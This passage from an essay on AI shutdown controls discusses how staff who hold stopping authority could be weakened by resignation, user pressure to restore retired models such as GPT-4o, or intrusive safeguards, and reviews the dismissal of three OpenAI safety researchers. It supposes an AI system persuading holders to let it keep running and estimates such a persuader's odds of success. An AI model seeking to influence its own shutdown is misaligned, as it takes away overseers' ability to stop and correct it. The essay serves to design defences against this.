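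Under Amodei's distinction, watching over patients in the hospital example is a task, while deciding whether the system may continue is governance, so on his stated view people should keep that decision. But a holder could read his remark about life-critical cases as a reason to trust the system most when lives are at stake. A company should tell its holders explicitly that letting AI do a vital job doesn't give it a say in its own shutdown.

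Resignation may weaken a holder's willingness to use shutdown controls as much as enthusiasm does. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, describes a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told a Harvard audience that people agree on this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who said that rule by AI was "not my preferred outcome" but saw no alternative. Someone who thinks the outcome is already settled has less reason to risk colleagues' anger by stopping a run.

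These reports don't show how common such views are among holders. If they are common in one department, they could lead several holders to make the same mistake without any persuader. Rejecting candidates for their opinions would be a poor remedy, because candidates would learn to hide their views. It would be especially awkward at a company whose leaders have taken a public position, as Sam Altman and Greg Brockman did on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. An employer can instead ask candidates whether they would carry out the stopping rule, and watch what they do in drills.

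### Pressure from users

Even if a holder follows the rule, others may reverse the decision. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, a popular older model, from ChatGPT without warning. Some users complained that the change had disrupted their work routines, and others wrote as if they had lost a friend. Within about a day Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and it returned within a week. He also promised plenty of notice before any later retirement.

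Several families later sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to relatives' suicides, which OpenAI has contested. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model, and it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT about two weeks later. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

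The first withdrawal was a product decision, not a safety stop, and nothing suggests that GPT-4o organised the protests. But the company reversed the decision within days, partly because people had grown attached to the model. If enough users argued for a system's return after a safety stop, it might be restored without ever talking to a holder. Isolating the engineer on duty would not prevent this, because users can still reach the executives.

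Complaints are good evidence of what people have lost, and the company should respond by offering a substitute or helping them move their work. But the people who approve a restart should not count the number of complaints, or the subscriptions at risk, as evidence that the system is safe.

### What the safeguards cost staff

Many of these safeguards are unpleasant for the people who hold the controls. They may have to accept drills that deceive them, recorded conversations with the system, and colleagues who report their odd decisions. A holder who is replaced may look gullible, however often managers say that a transfer carries no blame. Holders may also seem persuaded if they argue that a run is safe, or unstable if they keep demanding a stop, so saying little is safest for their careers.

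Failing to report persuasion attempts also weakens security. In the earlier model of reporting, if each attempt has a 1% chance of success and holders report 5% of attempts, a persuader has about a 17% chance of succeeding before anyone reports an attempt. If fear reduces reporting to 1%, that chance rises to 50%.

A company can intrude less on the people who hold the controls by recording what the system writes to them but not their private messages. It can also make the role voluntary, pay extra for it, and let people give it up without explanation.

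### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The conflict between security and open disagreement became public at OpenAI on 1 October 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the attack.

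OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the safety recommendations the three had made and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company has not published details of the violations.

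The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told, only verbally, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni said he was told that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing company secrets. Wang said she was told that she was dismissed for opening an executive's email. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three write that Wang had received access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it and had reported the accidental click within minutes. They also write that policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still developing while they worked on it, and that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

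According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reportedly dismissed three employees after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages in chats with a researcher at another safety organisation. Most insider-threat programs would flag frequent outside contact, disappearing messages and access to an executive's inbox, but these can also have innocent explanations, particularly for people whose work involves outside auditors. The public evidence is not enough to decide which account is right, and nobody has suggested that an AI system influenced the three.

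Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, colleagues who don't know what the three did can't tell which contacts are safe. That matters because insiders may see a problem early. Constantin reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack.

The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A company with shutdown controls should do this before a dispute arises. If it accuses someone of a breach, it should give them written reasons and a chance to respond to someone outside their management line. Privacy may prevent it from telling everyone else the details, but it can still say which rule it applied.

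The lawmakers also wanted a promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. An unlimited promise could protect someone who reveals how the shutdown controls work, perhaps because a persuader has convinced them that going public is responsible. A narrower promise could protect any good-faith disclosure to a named auditor, a board committee or a regulator, even if the employee is mistaken.
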